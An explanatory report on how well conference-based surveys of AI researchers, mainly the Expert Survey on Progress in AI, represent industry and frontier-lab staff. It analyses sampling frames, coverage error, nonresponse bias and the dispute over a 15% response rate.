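# How well surveys of AI conference authors represent industry and frontier-lab staff

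## What conference-based surveys of AI researchers are

Much of what the public hears about AI researchers' opinions comes from questionnaires that survey teams email to people who have published scientific papers. The longest-running series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Its questions cover when AI might reach human-level abilities, how fast progress will be, and how good or bad the consequences may be. AI Impacts invites people who recently published at leading AI venues, mostly large annual conferences such as NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems) and ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning). Surveys of this kind are conference-based, meaning that they select people by where they have published, regardless of who employs them.

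The results then circulate as the views of "AI researchers". The phrase appears in the titles of Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026), a news article about a new survey, and Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, in which a team at University College London (UCL) describes its own survey. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the 2024 ESPAI in much the same terms.

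Many readers of such headlines take "researchers" to mean the people building the strongest models. Those people work at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. But the word also covers professors, doctoral students and research staff at companies that have never trained a large model, and the survey teams did not set out to distinguish these groups. To judge whether we can still learn anything about frontier labs from their data, we need some measurement terms.

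### The survey terms

A reader might open the 2023 ESPAI hoping to learn what frontier-lab builders think. Here, a frontier-lab builder is a researcher or engineer who works directly on training or developing a frontier lab's models. The term excludes the company's lawyers, salespeople and other staff.

A survey's target population is the group its conclusions are supposed to describe. This report is concerned with industry and frontier-lab staff, whereas *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes its participants as researchers who had published in top-tier AI venues. A survey can represent those researchers well without representing industry and frontier-lab staff.

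The sampling frame is the list from which the surveyors draw the people they invite. In 2023 it consisted of people who had published in 2022 at any of six venues. Coverage error arises when the frame leaves out part of the target population. An engineer who spent 2022 training a model at a frontier lab, and whose name appeared on no paper at those six venues, had no chance of an invitation. How much this matters depends on how many such people there are and how far their views differ from those of their listed colleagues:

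coverage error = (share left out) × (average answer of those listed − average answer of those left out)

For example, suppose the list misses half of all builders, and 60% of the listed builders would answer yes to some question but only 40% of the missing ones would. The true figure for all builders is 50%, but a survey would give 60% even if every listed builder answered. Sending a second round of invitations to the same list would not correct this error.

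The response rate is the share of people successfully contacted who answer. The 2023 team had 18,459 working email addresses and received 2,778 responses, or 15%. Nonresponse bias arises when the people who answer differ in their views from the people who do not. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 questions and declined to take part because he thought their framing promoted the idea that AI is an existential threat. One refusal has little effect on a survey of this size, but if many people declined for the same reason, the results would underrepresent their view. The same would happen if people already worried about AI were especially likely to reply.

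Nonresponse bias is calculated in the same way as coverage bias, with the people who did not answer in place of the people missing from the list. If respondents and nonrespondents differ by 10 points, the result is off by 8.5 points at a 15% response rate and by 5 points at a 50% response rate. If the two groups do not differ, there is no bias at any response rate. A low response rate therefore allows for bias but does not prove that any exists, and critics and defenders of ESPAI disagree about how large the bias is.

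A subgroup is a set of respondents that analysts look at separately. The usual one in these surveys is industry, which covers anyone the analysts class as working for a company, whether or not it is a frontier lab. Subgroups are smaller than headline totals suggest, partly because each respondent gets only some of the questions. To keep the 2023 questionnaire short, Grace and colleagues asked each person about only four of 39 tasks that AI might learn to do, so each task drew around 250 estimates from industry and non-industry respondents combined.

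Coverage error and nonresponse bias can also differ between subgroups. A list of conference authors might include nearly every active academic in machine learning but miss much of a company's engineering staff. The sample as a whole could then pass checks even if the industry figures were inaccurate, because academics would make up most of it.

### The main surveys

The table lists the main surveys relevant to this question. The numbers for the ESPAI rounds come from Grace and colleagues, AI Impacts' summary of its surveys, and its *FAQ* on the survey's methodology. An asterisk marks an estimate calculated from the other figures, and a dash marks a number that none of these sources gives.

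| Survey | Who was on the list | Invited | Answered | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI 2016 | Authors at NeurIPS and ICML | – | 352 | Somewhat higher than in 2023 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 2018 authors at NeurIPS and ICML | 3,030 or 2,652 | 524 | 17% or 20%* |
| ESPAI 2022 | A random half of 2021 authors at NeurIPS and ICML | About 4,300* | 738 | 17% |
| NLP Community Metasurvey, 2022 | Authors at computational linguistics conferences | – | 327 | 5% of a target population of 6,323* |
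| ESPAI 2023 | 2022 authors at six venues | 18,459 | 2,778 | 15% |
| UCL survey, 2024 | A population the survey team selected | Roughly 100,000* | More than 4,200 | 4% |
| ESPAI 2024 | Authors at leading AI venues | Tens of thousands | 1,580 | Probably under 8%* |

Accounts of the 2019 survey by Baobao Zhang and colleagues differ on how many people it contacted. The response rate is 17% if it contacted 3,030 people, and 20% if it contacted 2,652, the figure Grace and colleagues give. A three-point difference between two surveys' response rates may therefore be due only to what each team counted as a contact.

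The NLP Community Metasurvey polled researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. Unlike the others in the column, its 5% figure is the share of the whole target population that took part, including people who may never have heard of the survey. The response rate among those the organisers reached must be the same or higher.

The best available evidence of the 2024 ESPAI's response rate is AI Impacts' remark that it invited tens of thousands of people that year. If that means at least 20,000, the 1,580 responses give a rate of no more than 8%, about half the 15% of 2023. The phrase is too loose to give a reliable exact figure, but a 15% rate would mean only about 10,500 invitations, which is hard to reconcile with "tens of thousands". AI Impacts also describes the 2024 round as the largest survey of AI researchers conducted at the time, although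 its 2023 round had 1,198 more respondents.

The UCL survey has the most respondents in the table and the lowest confirmed response rate. Tech Brew (2025) reported more than 4,200 respondents, surveyed in the summer of 2024. AI Impacts, which runs a competing survey, objects that the UCL team chose the population itself without making the selection transparent, and that it apparently excluded 20% of the completed questionnaires. However, AI Impacts also says in the same document that the two surveys recruited in similar ways. For every survey in the table, having more respondents reduces chance variation but does not correct for people who were missing from the list or ignored the email.

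### Why surveyors use lists of authors

"AI expert" has no official definition. Unlike physicians, AI experts aren't licensed or listed on a professional register, so a survey team has to find them some other way.

One way to select experts for a survey is to choose particular groups of them. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom sent a short questionnaire to four groups to learn what probabilities "the best experts" gave to various developments, as reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The results of such a survey depend heavily on which groups the surveyors choose, and there is no neutral standard for showing that other groups would have been a better choice.

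Another way to recruit respondents is to let experts volunteer or nominate each other. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study, in which a panel of experts gives its judgments over several rounds. Its organisers recruited 272 people from 37 countries through a database they had compiled, nominations from participants, a public self-nomination form and professional networks. This suits a study that needs specialists in 24 kinds of risk, but it means nobody can say what larger group the 272 represent or what share of that group declined to take part.

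Sampling from a list of conference authors avoids much of this. Conference proceedings are public, so anyone can look up who published at NeurIPS in a given year and check whether the surveyors describe their population fairly. AI Impacts says it chose the method for transparency. It writes to every author it can contact at a set of top venues, while other surveyors use their own judgment of who is an expert or let a link spread from person to person. Because the list exists before the survey, the surveyors know how many people they are sampling from and can calculate a proper response rate. They can also research people who never replied, and in 2023 the ESPAI team looked up demographic details for many of them. Surveyors can apply the same selection rule in later years, which is important because the series mainly measures change over time.

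Choosing the venues still requires judgment. AI Impacts defends its choice on the ground that most machine learning research appears at conferences, and that researchers widely regard NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations) as the top tier. In 2023 it expanded from NeurIPS and ICML to include ICLR, the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, and the AAAI and IJCAI conferences, which it calls "tier 1.5" and which cover a wider range of AI topics. People can dispute the selection, but they can see exactly what it is, and it involves six venues rather than thousands of individual people.

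Conference-based surveys use publication as the test of expertise, so a doctoral student with one accepted paper is eligible while a veteran engineer with none is not. The Delphi study did better here. One way to qualify was two years' experience in a relevant role, including a role at an AI research lab, so an engineer who had never published could take part. This limitation is probably small for a survey of the academic field, but it grows with the share of the target population that doesn't publish its work.

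### Three populations

Most misreadings of these surveys run together three groups of people that overlap without coinciding.

Published AI researchers are people who have written papers that appeared at recognised venues. A conference-based survey draws its sample from this group, and its results describe this group most directly. Industry AI researchers do AI research for any kind of company, such as a frontier lab, a bank, a chip designer or a small start-up, whether or not they publish. Frontier-lab builders are part of industry, and only some of them publish.

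A university professor with a paper at ICML is a published researcher but doesn't work in industry or build frontier models. A scientist who publishes work on improving product recommendations for an online shop is a published researcher in industry, but doesn't build frontier models either. A Google DeepMind researcher who trains models and presents at NeurIPS belongs to all three groups. An engineer who keeps the same training run going but writes no papers works in industry and builds frontier models, but won't appear on any author list.

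It is easy to confuse a broad group of researchers with its most influential members. The UCL team's respondents worked in industry, academia and government in more than 90 countries, yet an article published by Responsible AI UK describes them as "those closest to the technology and most influential in steering its development". Some of them surely fit that description, but only a small part of the broad population does.

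Frontier labs employ enough people that a survey could hope to reach some of them. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a public statement on the speed of AI development. People sign a statement because they agree with it, so the list doesn't show what their colleagues think, and some signatories may not build AI systems. But the list does give a lower limit on the number of people at these companies, and that limit is more than two fifths of the number who answered the 2023 ESPAI.

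Researchers can also define a survey population by employer. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) surveyed Anthropic staff as a separate group and compared their answers with those of US adults. The results can describe that company's staff because people were included for working there, though the survey covers only one lab and includes many employees who don't build its models. In a conference-based survey, researchers find people through their papers and only afterwards classify them by employer.

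## Who gets onto the list: sampling from published authors

For the 2023 ESPAI, Grace and colleagues collected about 21,800 authors' names from papers published at six venues in 2022. They found email addresses for 20,066 of them (92%) by searching those papers, other AI publications and elsewhere. They sent an advance notice to a pilot group of 2,006 people on 5 October 2023 and to the rest on 10 October. Invitations followed on 11 and 15 October, and the survey closed on 24 October. Emails to 1,607 of the addresses bounced or failed.

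| Stage | People remaining | Lost at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| All AI researchers, published or not | Unknown | – |
| Named on a 2022 paper at one of the six venues | About 21,800 | Unknown |
| Email address found | 20,066 | About 1,700 |
| Address working | 18,459 | 1,607 |

The team had no working email address for about 15% of the names it collected from the papers. The totals don't separate university researchers from company staff, so the proportion of each among the missing names is unknown.

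People who had changed jobs probably dropped out here most often. A paper usually lists the email address its author had when writing it, and by October 2023 the papers on the list were roughly ten to 21 months old. A doctoral student who published in early 2022, graduated and joined a frontier lab could easily have lost the university account by then, and a researcher who moved between labs could just as easily have lost the old lab's account. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports that 13 of the AlphaFold2 paper's 29 named authors have since left the company. The paper described DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, and the figure is from Zeki Data, a British firm that tracks technical staff through public information. Those departures took years, so they don't show how many addresses lapse in ten to 21 months, but they suggest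 that an old paper is a poor guide to a lab's current staff.

Invitations sent to abandoned addresses don't always bounce. A university may keep a former student's mailbox open long after the student stops reading it. An invitation sent there counts as delivered, and the former student is counted as not responding, despite never having seen it. The 2023 figures also may not hold for other rounds, because AI Impacts says its procedure for finding addresses has varied in minor ways over the years.

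The 2022 round left out a much larger share of the authors it had found, but this mattered less because the omission was random. The ESPAI team was splitting the email addresses equally with another survey, so it invited a randomly chosen half of the 2021 NeurIPS and ICML authors. Random omission makes the results less precise, but on average it removes academics and frontier-lab staff in the same proportion. Omission causes bias when the reason people are missing is related to their views, and frontier-lab staff are often missing because of their jobs.

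### Staff without a conference paper

People who build AI systems at frontier labs could be missing from the 2023 list for several reasons. Some never publish. Some do work that a paper depends on, such as running a computing cluster or preparing training data, but aren't named as authors. Others are credited only in documents published outside conferences, such as a technical report on a new model or a system card, a lab's own account of how it tested a model and what risks it found.

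OpenAI's output gives some idea of how much research appears outside conferences. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) reviewed 180 publications that OpenAI had written or co-written. Of these, 137 were on arXiv, a public server where researchers post papers without waiting for peer review, and 43 were on the company's own website. Someone whose only publication that year was among the 43 would probably not appear on a list of conference authors. Someone whose only publication was among the 137 would appear only if one of the chosen venues had also accepted it. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) suggests that industry is moving towards these outlets, which are cheaper and faster than publishing at a conference. Its examples are Meta's LLaMA report, which came out only on arXiv, and OpenAI's GPT-4 report, which appeared on a corporate website.

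Some labs have also made it harder for their staff to publish. According to Nolan, the *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. DeepMind said at the time that it remained committed to publishing research. Huang and Weinberg reported in *The Information* that Meta had required its Fundamental AI Research lab to submit work to an additional review before publication, which some of the lab's researchers saw as a new restriction on their freedom to share their work. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* also finds that frontier labs are disclosing less, although it is referring to disclosure in general, not conference papers specifically.

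An embargo by itself may only move an author from one year's list to the next, but a review that stops a paper altogether has a lasting effect that will vary across a company. DeepMind's embargo covers generative AI, so it most affects people whose work is close to Gemini, the company's main family of models, while robotics researchers may still be able to publish much as before. These rules came too late to affect a list of 2022 papers, but they give a reason to expect that a list drawn up today would cover DeepMind's model builders less well than the 2023 ESPAI did.

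Some industry staff joined after the papers came out. Zeki's analysis, as Nolan describes it, covers 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies in August 2026. It includes research scientists, research engineers, machine-learning engineers, applied scientists and "members of technical staff", a job title common at AI labs. It excludes managers, executives, interns and non-technical staff. This count is a better measure of frontier-lab builders than total headcount, though it still includes engineers who don't work on the main models, and it may be too low because it relies on public information. The 2023 ESPAI found only slightly more names, about 21,800, among all authors worldwide who had published at its six venues.

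Since 2022, research and engineering headcount has grown by roughly 97% a year at OpenAI, 152% at Anthropic and 27% at Google DeepMind. If growth were steady, at least 49% of these staff at OpenAI, 60% at Anthropic and 21% at DeepMind would at any moment have joined within the previous 12 months. Real hiring is less regular, but a list based on past papers still goes out of date quickly at a fast-growing lab.

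A new recruit hired straight from a doctoral programme may well be on the list, with a recent conference paper under a university's name, and would get the invitation if the email address still worked. A recruit from an ordinary software company probably has no such paper.

Of the reasons people are missing from the list, only missing and failed email addresses have been counted. It is well documented that labs release some work outside conferences, that some labs restrict publication, and that labs hire quickly, but the number of builders this keeps off the list is an inference. Measuring it would require matching a lab's staff against the chosen venues' author lists, year by year.

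### Industry's share of conference papers

Companies can appear to dominate the big AI conferences. Google was a top-level sponsor of ICML 2026, had a booth there and took part in 27 workshops. Researchers have worried about industry's weight in the field for some time. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson (2023) examined 115,234 papers and concluded that industry was increasingly dominating AI research, according to *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (2026).

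More recent data, by contrast, show a decline in industry's share of papers. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, used language models to classify 56,800 papers from 2014 to 2024 at five of the six ESPAI venues, all except the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. The share of empirical papers with at least one industry author peaked between 2018 and 2021 and then fell notably, though it was still higher at the end of the period than at the start. The conferences grew tenfold over the same years, from 1,206 papers to 12,026, so a falling share doesn't necessarily mean fewer industry papers. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, which looks at research funding instead of authors' employers, also finds a decline, from 11% of papers at top AI conferences in 2020 to 9% in 2022.

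Coakley and colleagues suggest that the papers companies still submit may be essentially academic research by people with academic backgrounds. They offer this as a possible explanation for why industry papers now document their methods better than they used to, but don't test it directly. If they are right, the industry authors on a survey's list would be the ones who most resemble the academics on it, and comparing the two groups would tend to understate any real difference between academia and industry.

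Google is the easiest frontier developer to follow because it announces how many papers it has at each major conference. *Google at NeurIPS 2025* (Google Research, 2025) reports over 175 accepted papers, a little over 3% of the 5,290 listed in the conference's fact sheet (NeurIPS, 2025). *Google at ICML 2026* (Google Research, 2026) reports over 130 papers, about 2% of the 6,352 accepted papers given in *ICML 2026 Review* (Xu, 2026), a company blog post that repeats the official totals. *Google at ICLR 2026* (Google Research, 2026) reports over 95 papers.

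Google's output at ICML has not kept pace with hiring at DeepMind. Google Research's *Google at ICML 2025* (2025) reported over 140 papers, slightly more than in 2026, while DeepMind's technical staff has been growing by about a quarter each year. The comparison is rough because the paper counts are rounded and cover all of Google, so they also can't show how many authors build Gemini and how many do unrelated work elsewhere in the company.

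A company can contribute only 2% or 3% of the papers at a conference and still be among its most prominent institutions, because academic papers come from so many universities. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) counted papers on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that frontier labs specialise in. It attributed 4,851 papers to 611 academic institutions, 1,425 to 163 companies and 239 to other bodies. Google and Microsoft each produced more than any single university, but even in this field industry accounted for only about 22% of the papers.

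Much of industry's output also comes from companies other than the best-known frontier labs. *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) ranks Microsoft Research Asia first among companies, with 612 papers, and Alibaba second, with 544. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is in the top ten. Google is, but with only 57 papers, less than half the number it reports for a single ICML, so the ranking is a poor guide to the companies' total output. It still illustrates that industry authors at a conference can work for very different employers.

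Some developers of large models still publish. *From Beijing to San Francisco* (Praas, Spanz and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers from Qwen, Alibaba's model team, led one of the three best papers at NeurIPS 2025. Survey coverage probably differs a lot between labs, which a single figure for "frontier labs" would hide.

### Papers, author slots and people

Most figures for industry's share count papers, whereas survey invitations go to people. A third possible unit is the author slot, which is one name on one paper. A researcher with four papers fills four slots but should receive one invitation. People who opened the 2023 ESPAI had published at an average of 1.3 of the six venues in 2022, so adding up the author counts for each venue would have counted many of them more than once.

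Industry's share of a conference can vary considerably depending on whether the unit is papers, author slots or people. Imagine a conference with 100 papers, each by five authors. Thirty of the papers have two industry authors and three university authors each, and the rest have only university authors. If a paper counts as industry when it has at least one industry author, industry's share of papers is 30%. Its share of author slots is 60 out of 500, or 12%. If those 60 slots belong to 30 people with two papers each, and the 440 academic slots belong to 370 people, industry makes up 30 of 400 people, or 7.5%. A survey team's mailing list would have this last share, because it includes each person once.

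These numbers are invented, and industry's share can also rise in the last step, from slots to people. If each of the 60 industry slots belonged to a different person, industry's share of people would be about 14%, slightly above its share of slots. But the drop from papers to slots occurs whenever industry authors mostly write with academics. *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* finds that such joint papers have increased since 2017 and 2018, both in number and as a proportion of all papers. A rise in joint papers can therefore increase industry's share of papers without adding many more industry researchers to the list.

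Authors with two employers complicate the count further. Praas and colleagues analysed the affiliations on every accepted NeurIPS 2025 paper and report that many leading authors now combine a university post with a research position at a major AI lab. Analysts tallying affiliations can count such an author in both sectors, but the author still gets one survey invitation and gives one set of answers.

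### A hypothetical lab with 1,000 researchers

Suppose a frontier lab has 1,000 research staff, and 150 of them published at the chosen venues in the year a survey covers. Those 150 would be on the list, and the other 850 would have no chance of being invited.

Suppose also that 60% of the 150 expect AI to reach some milestone within ten years, but only 40% of the 850 do. The true figure for the lab's research staff is 43%. A survey in which all 150 took part would report 60%, which is 17 points too high. Payments and reminders can't correct this or any other coverage error. At the 2023 ESPAI's response rate, about 22 of the 150 would reply, and probably fewer, since industry researchers were less likely than others to take part. This nonresponse would add further problems.

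The error could also run in the opposite direction, or there could be no error if the 850 hold the same mix of views as the 150. There is reason to doubt that they do, because the 150 are more likely to care about publishing and to work on subjects that the company doesn't consider commercially sensitive, while more of the 850 will spend their days on the next unreleased model. These differences plausibly affect what people expect from AI, but author lists don't show whether there is an effect or in which direction.

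A survey team could leave out fewer of the people who build AI systems by accepting papers from a longer period, say five years instead of one. This would add those who published as students and then stopped. The list would also contain more outdated addresses, and it would still leave out engineers who have never written a paper.

### From two venues to six

The ESPAI team did test one feature of its list, the expansion from two venues to six in 2023. If the newly included authors thought differently, the 2022 and 2023 rounds would be hard to compare. Grace and colleagues therefore divided the 2023 participants into those who had published at NeurIPS or ICML (58%) and those who had published only at the four added venues. They then compared the dates by which each group gave various milestones a 50% chance of being feasible.

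The groups gave very similar dates, differing by less than seven months for 35 of the 38 milestones. They differed by about three months on when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which the full sample placed 24 years away. The gaps were larger for three milestones: 1.3 years for handling telephone banking, 4.5 years for playing all Atari games, and 6.3 years for the full automation of labour. The 6.3-year gap is less striking given that the full sample placed full automation 93 years away.

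This is good evidence that the choice among leading venues has little effect on the forecasts, so NeurIPS and ICML probably don't attract people with unusual expectations about AI. But everyone in both groups had published a paper at one of the six venues. An engineer at OpenAI with no such paper was in neither group, so that engineer's beliefs could not have affected the gap between them.

Grace and colleagues found that citation counts had no significant effect on forecasts of when machines will outperform people at every task, in an analysis of about 230 participants. This does not establish that people who publish nothing would give similar forecasts. An author with few citations is often just early in their career, while a frontier-lab builder with none may have years of experience and may have seen results that the company has not released. The survey contains no group of authors comparable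 to such builders.

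## Who answers: low response rates and self-selection

In the 2023 ESPAI, about 85% of listed authors with working email addresses did not answer. Nobody knows their opinions, but many have public web pages and publication records, so a survey team can at least look up their backgrounds.

Grace and colleagues compared random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. They used public data to make best guesses about each person's gender, region, citation count, year of starting a PhD, and whether the person worked in industry or academia. Industry researchers were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, which was the largest difference, and women were 66% as common. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the people contacted overall, and people in Asia were 84% as likely.

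Company researchers were the most underrepresented group, but the paper's abstract does not mention this. In the abstract, the same team writes that "most groups responded at similar rates", which may be fair as a count of all the categories they checked. Their appendix gives the industry figure.

### Response rates in industry and elsewhere

The paper gives the ratio for industry but not industry's shares of respondents and non-respondents, so calculating response rates requires an assumption. If 30% of non-respondents worked in industry, the share among respondents would be 61% of that, or about 18%. Out of every 100 people contacted, 15 answered, including 2.7 from industry, and 85 did not, including 25.5 from industry. Industry's response rate would therefore be 2.7 out of 28.2, or about 10%, compared with about 17% for everyone else.

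The 10% response rate for industry follows from the ratio and the overall response rate, so it doesn't depend on the assumption that industry made up 30% of non-respondents. A different share would change only the rate for everyone else, to 16% if industry made up 20% of non-respondents and 18% if it made up 40%.

Chance is unlikely to explain the gap. With a 30% share, the 95% interval for the ratio is roughly 0.48 to 0.78, which corresponds to an industry response rate between 8% and 12%. If only 10% of non-respondents worked in industry, the interval would be much wider but still below 1.

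Mistakes in the data could matter more. If the team guessed people's employers wrongly equally often in both samples, the true gap between the samples would be larger than the measured one. Abandoned mailboxes would have the opposite effect if they belonged mostly to people who had left universities for companies, because some of industry's low response rate would then come from out-of-date addresses rather than refusals.

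Seniority could lower the rate further. If the effects of working in industry and having 1,000 citations are independent, an industry researcher with that many citations had only about a 7% chance of answering. The effects may overlap, which would make the chance higher. These estimates are not specific to frontier labs, whose staff could have answered more or less often than the rest of industry.

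### How nonresponse becomes bias

A low response rate distorts a result only if the decision to answer is connected with the opinion in question. Survey statisticians express this as a formula:

bias = covariance of the chance of answering and the opinion ÷ average chance of answering

The covariance is positive when people who score higher on the opinion tend to be more likely to answer, negative when they tend to be less likely, and zero when there is no such tendency. *Against All Odds*, a paper on how well random samples hold up as response rates fall, credits this definition of nonresponse bias to the statistician Jelke Bethlehem.

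Suppose 25% of researchers are worried about AI, and they have a 24% chance of answering a survey, while the others have a 12% chance. Of every 100 people contacted, six worried and nine unworried people answer on average. The response rate is then 15%, and 40% of respondents are worried, which is 15 percentage points above the true share. Dividing the covariance between being worried and the probability of answering (0.0225) by the response rate (0.15) gives the same bias.

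Xiao-Li Meng, another statistician, found a related identity that applies to any set of recorded answers, whether or not the surveyors drew a random sample. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* sets it out:

error = correlation × √((1 − f) / f) × standard deviation

Here f is the share of the population whose answers the survey recorded. The correlation is between a person's opinion and whether the survey recorded it. The standard deviation measures how much opinions vary across the population. It is 0.5 for a yes-or-no question on which people are evenly split.

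If 10% of the population answers, the square root is 3. With a correlation of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the error is 0.05 × 3 × 0.5 = 0.075, or 7.5 percentage points. The error is the same whether 100 people answer out of 1,000 or 10,000 out of 100,000. A properly random sample of 44 people would typically be off by about as much.

At a 10% response rate, a correlation as small as 0.05 between responding and saying yes means that 11.5% of the people who would say yes answer the survey, compared with 8.5% of those who would say no. Few survey teams could rule out a difference of that size.

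*Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) reports that by May 2021 a survey run through Facebook, with about 250,000 responses a week, overestimated the share of US adults with a first COVID-19 vaccine dose by 17 percentage points. A Census Bureau survey with about 75,000 responses a week overestimated it by 14. The researchers could measure these errors because the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention publishes vaccination counts. No official count exists of what AI researchers believe, so nobody can work out the correlation for ESPAI.

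The identity also applies whatever the reason an answer is missing, so it covers people left off the list as well as people who ignored the email. In the hypothetical lab with 1,000 research staff, 150 are on the list. At industry's 10% response rate, about 15 of them would reply, so f would be 1.5%. The same correlation of 0.05 would then produce an error of 20 points. At such a low f, however, that correlation is a stronger assumption than it looks, because it requires people on one side of the question to be about 2.4 times as likely to end up in the data as people on the other.

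### Comparing two biased groups

When a survey compares industry with academia, only the difference between the two groups' biases matters:

measured gap = true gap + (bias in industry − bias in academia)

Suppose 50% of industry researchers and 40% of academics agree with some statement. If self-selection adds six percentage points in each group, the survey reports 56% and 46%, and the gap is still 10 points. If it adds ten points in industry and four in academia, the survey reports 60% and 44%, and the gap grows to 16.

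Industry's lower response rate doesn't by itself make the biases unequal. Company staff might just be busier, so that each of them, whatever their views, is 40% less likely to answer than they would be in a university job. The covariance and the average chance of answering would then fall by the same proportion, leaving the bias unchanged. The biases differ when opinions affect the decision to answer differently in the two groups. Worry about AI might encourage a professor to answer but make a company employee reluctant to put that worry in writing. The biases would then have opposite signs, and the survey could hide or even reverse a real difference between the groups.

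Self-selection can distort trends less than it distorts estimates for a single year. *Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to the work on vaccine surveys, objects that Meng's correlation ignores sources of error other than sampling bias and doesn't help judge whether a survey is good for tracking trends. A survey that is 10 points too high every year still measures a rise correctly. ESPAI's estimates of how opinion has changed between rounds therefore deserve more trust than its estimates for any one year, provided that the kind of people who answer hasn't changed. The same reasoning doesn't support comparisons between industry and academia, because all that is known about the two groups' participation is that it differed.

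### The dispute over the 15% response rate

When AI Impacts announced the 2023 results on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter named lilly argued that a 15% response rate was too low to support conclusions about AI researchers in general. Some medical journals won't publish surveys with response rates below 60%. The commenter wrote that many researchers seem unconcerned about AI risk and may never have opened the survey. Respondents were also probably younger, less well paid, more often academic and more familiar with earlier rounds.

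AI Impacts replies that a 15% response rate is normal or even high for a survey of this kind. It cites an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26%, but the expected rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was only about 10%. This is a good answer to the criticism that the team recruited badly. It doesn't show that the people who answered resemble those who didn't, since a survey with a normal response rate can still be biased.

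A journal's 60% rule for response rates is not enough to judge whether a survey is biased. *The impact of nonresponse rates on nonresponse bias* (Groves and Peytcheva, 2008) pooled 59 studies designed to measure nonresponse bias. According to *Against All Odds*, this analysis and an earlier one by Groves found that the amount of nonresponse was not a good indicator of the amount of bias. *Issues Facing the Field* (Groves, Brick and colleagues, 2008) likewise calls nonresponse rates poor indicators of nonresponse error. A later analysis of 69 papers, by Cornesse and Bosnjak, did find that surveys with higher response rates tended to have less bias. Together, these findings suggest that a 15% response rate is a reason to look for bias but does not show how large the bias is.

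The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano estimated how much self-selection could have skewed the results. About 40% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly bad outcome. For the true figure to be only 20%, concerned researchers would have to be about three times as likely to answer as the rest. He found that implausible because the invitation said the survey was about progress in AI, and such an indirect link between opinion and topic rarely has so strong an effect. The largest differences in response rate between demographic groups were around 1.5-fold, which he took as a reasonable guess for opinions too. The true figure might then be 30% if concerned researchers were more likely to answer, or 50% if they were less likely.

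His method also works for other thresholds, and the table applies it to the question about the long-run impact of AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Among respondents, 58% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more, and 38% put it at 10% or more. Each row shows what the true shares would be if people at or above the threshold were more or less likely to answer than people below it.

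| Chance of answering, compared with people below the threshold | True share giving at least 5% | True share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Two thirds as likely | 67% | 48% |
| Equally likely | 58% | 38% |
| 1.5 times as likely | 48% | 29% |
| Twice as likely | 41% | 23% |
| Three times as likely | 31% | 17% |

The finding that many researchers see a real chance of catastrophe holds in every row of the table, but the median of 5% is less robust. That median requires at least half of researchers to give 5% or more, and a selection effect of about 1.4 would bring the share down to half. Christiano's guess of 1.5 would therefore put the true median slightly below 5% if concerned researchers were more likely to respond, but they might equally have been less likely to.

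### Evidence that concerned researchers did not flood the survey

AI Impacts gives several reasons to think the effect was small, most of them about how people decided whether to take part. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. It did include some of the organisers' names and affiliations and links to past surveys, so a curious or well-informed recipient could have guessed more. In 2022 Katja Grace had tried invitations with different logos, including that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for its concern about AI risk. All got response rates of 8–9% before reminders. She says this wasn't a careful experiment, because she was changing other parts of the email at the same time.

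Few people who began answering the 2023 survey dropped out. Of the 3,270 who opened it, 492 answered nothing, and 95% of the remaining 2,778 reached the end. On average, 96% of those who saw an ordinary question answered it. AI Impacts considers a worst case in which the least concerned 5% dropped out and the least concerned 5% of the rest skipped the extinction question, and finds that the median answer to that question would still be 5%. This nearly rules out bias from people quitting partway through. The 492 who answered nothing could have caused slightly more bias. If all of them would have given less than a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, the share giving 5% or more would fall from 58% to about 49%. That assumption is extreme, since many people open a survey and close it because they are busy. Dropout was higher in 2022, when only 73% of respondents finished.

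Another check compares respondents by how much they had already thought about the subject. People who had barely thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines are unlikely to have taken a survey to raise the alarm about them. AI Impacts finds that respondents who had given the topic little or very little thought gave a median extinction risk of 5%, the same as the whole sample. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had thought about it "a great deal", a group that probably includes nearly all the professional AI safety researchers who took part. Even if everyone in that group gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, about 53% of the other respondents did too.

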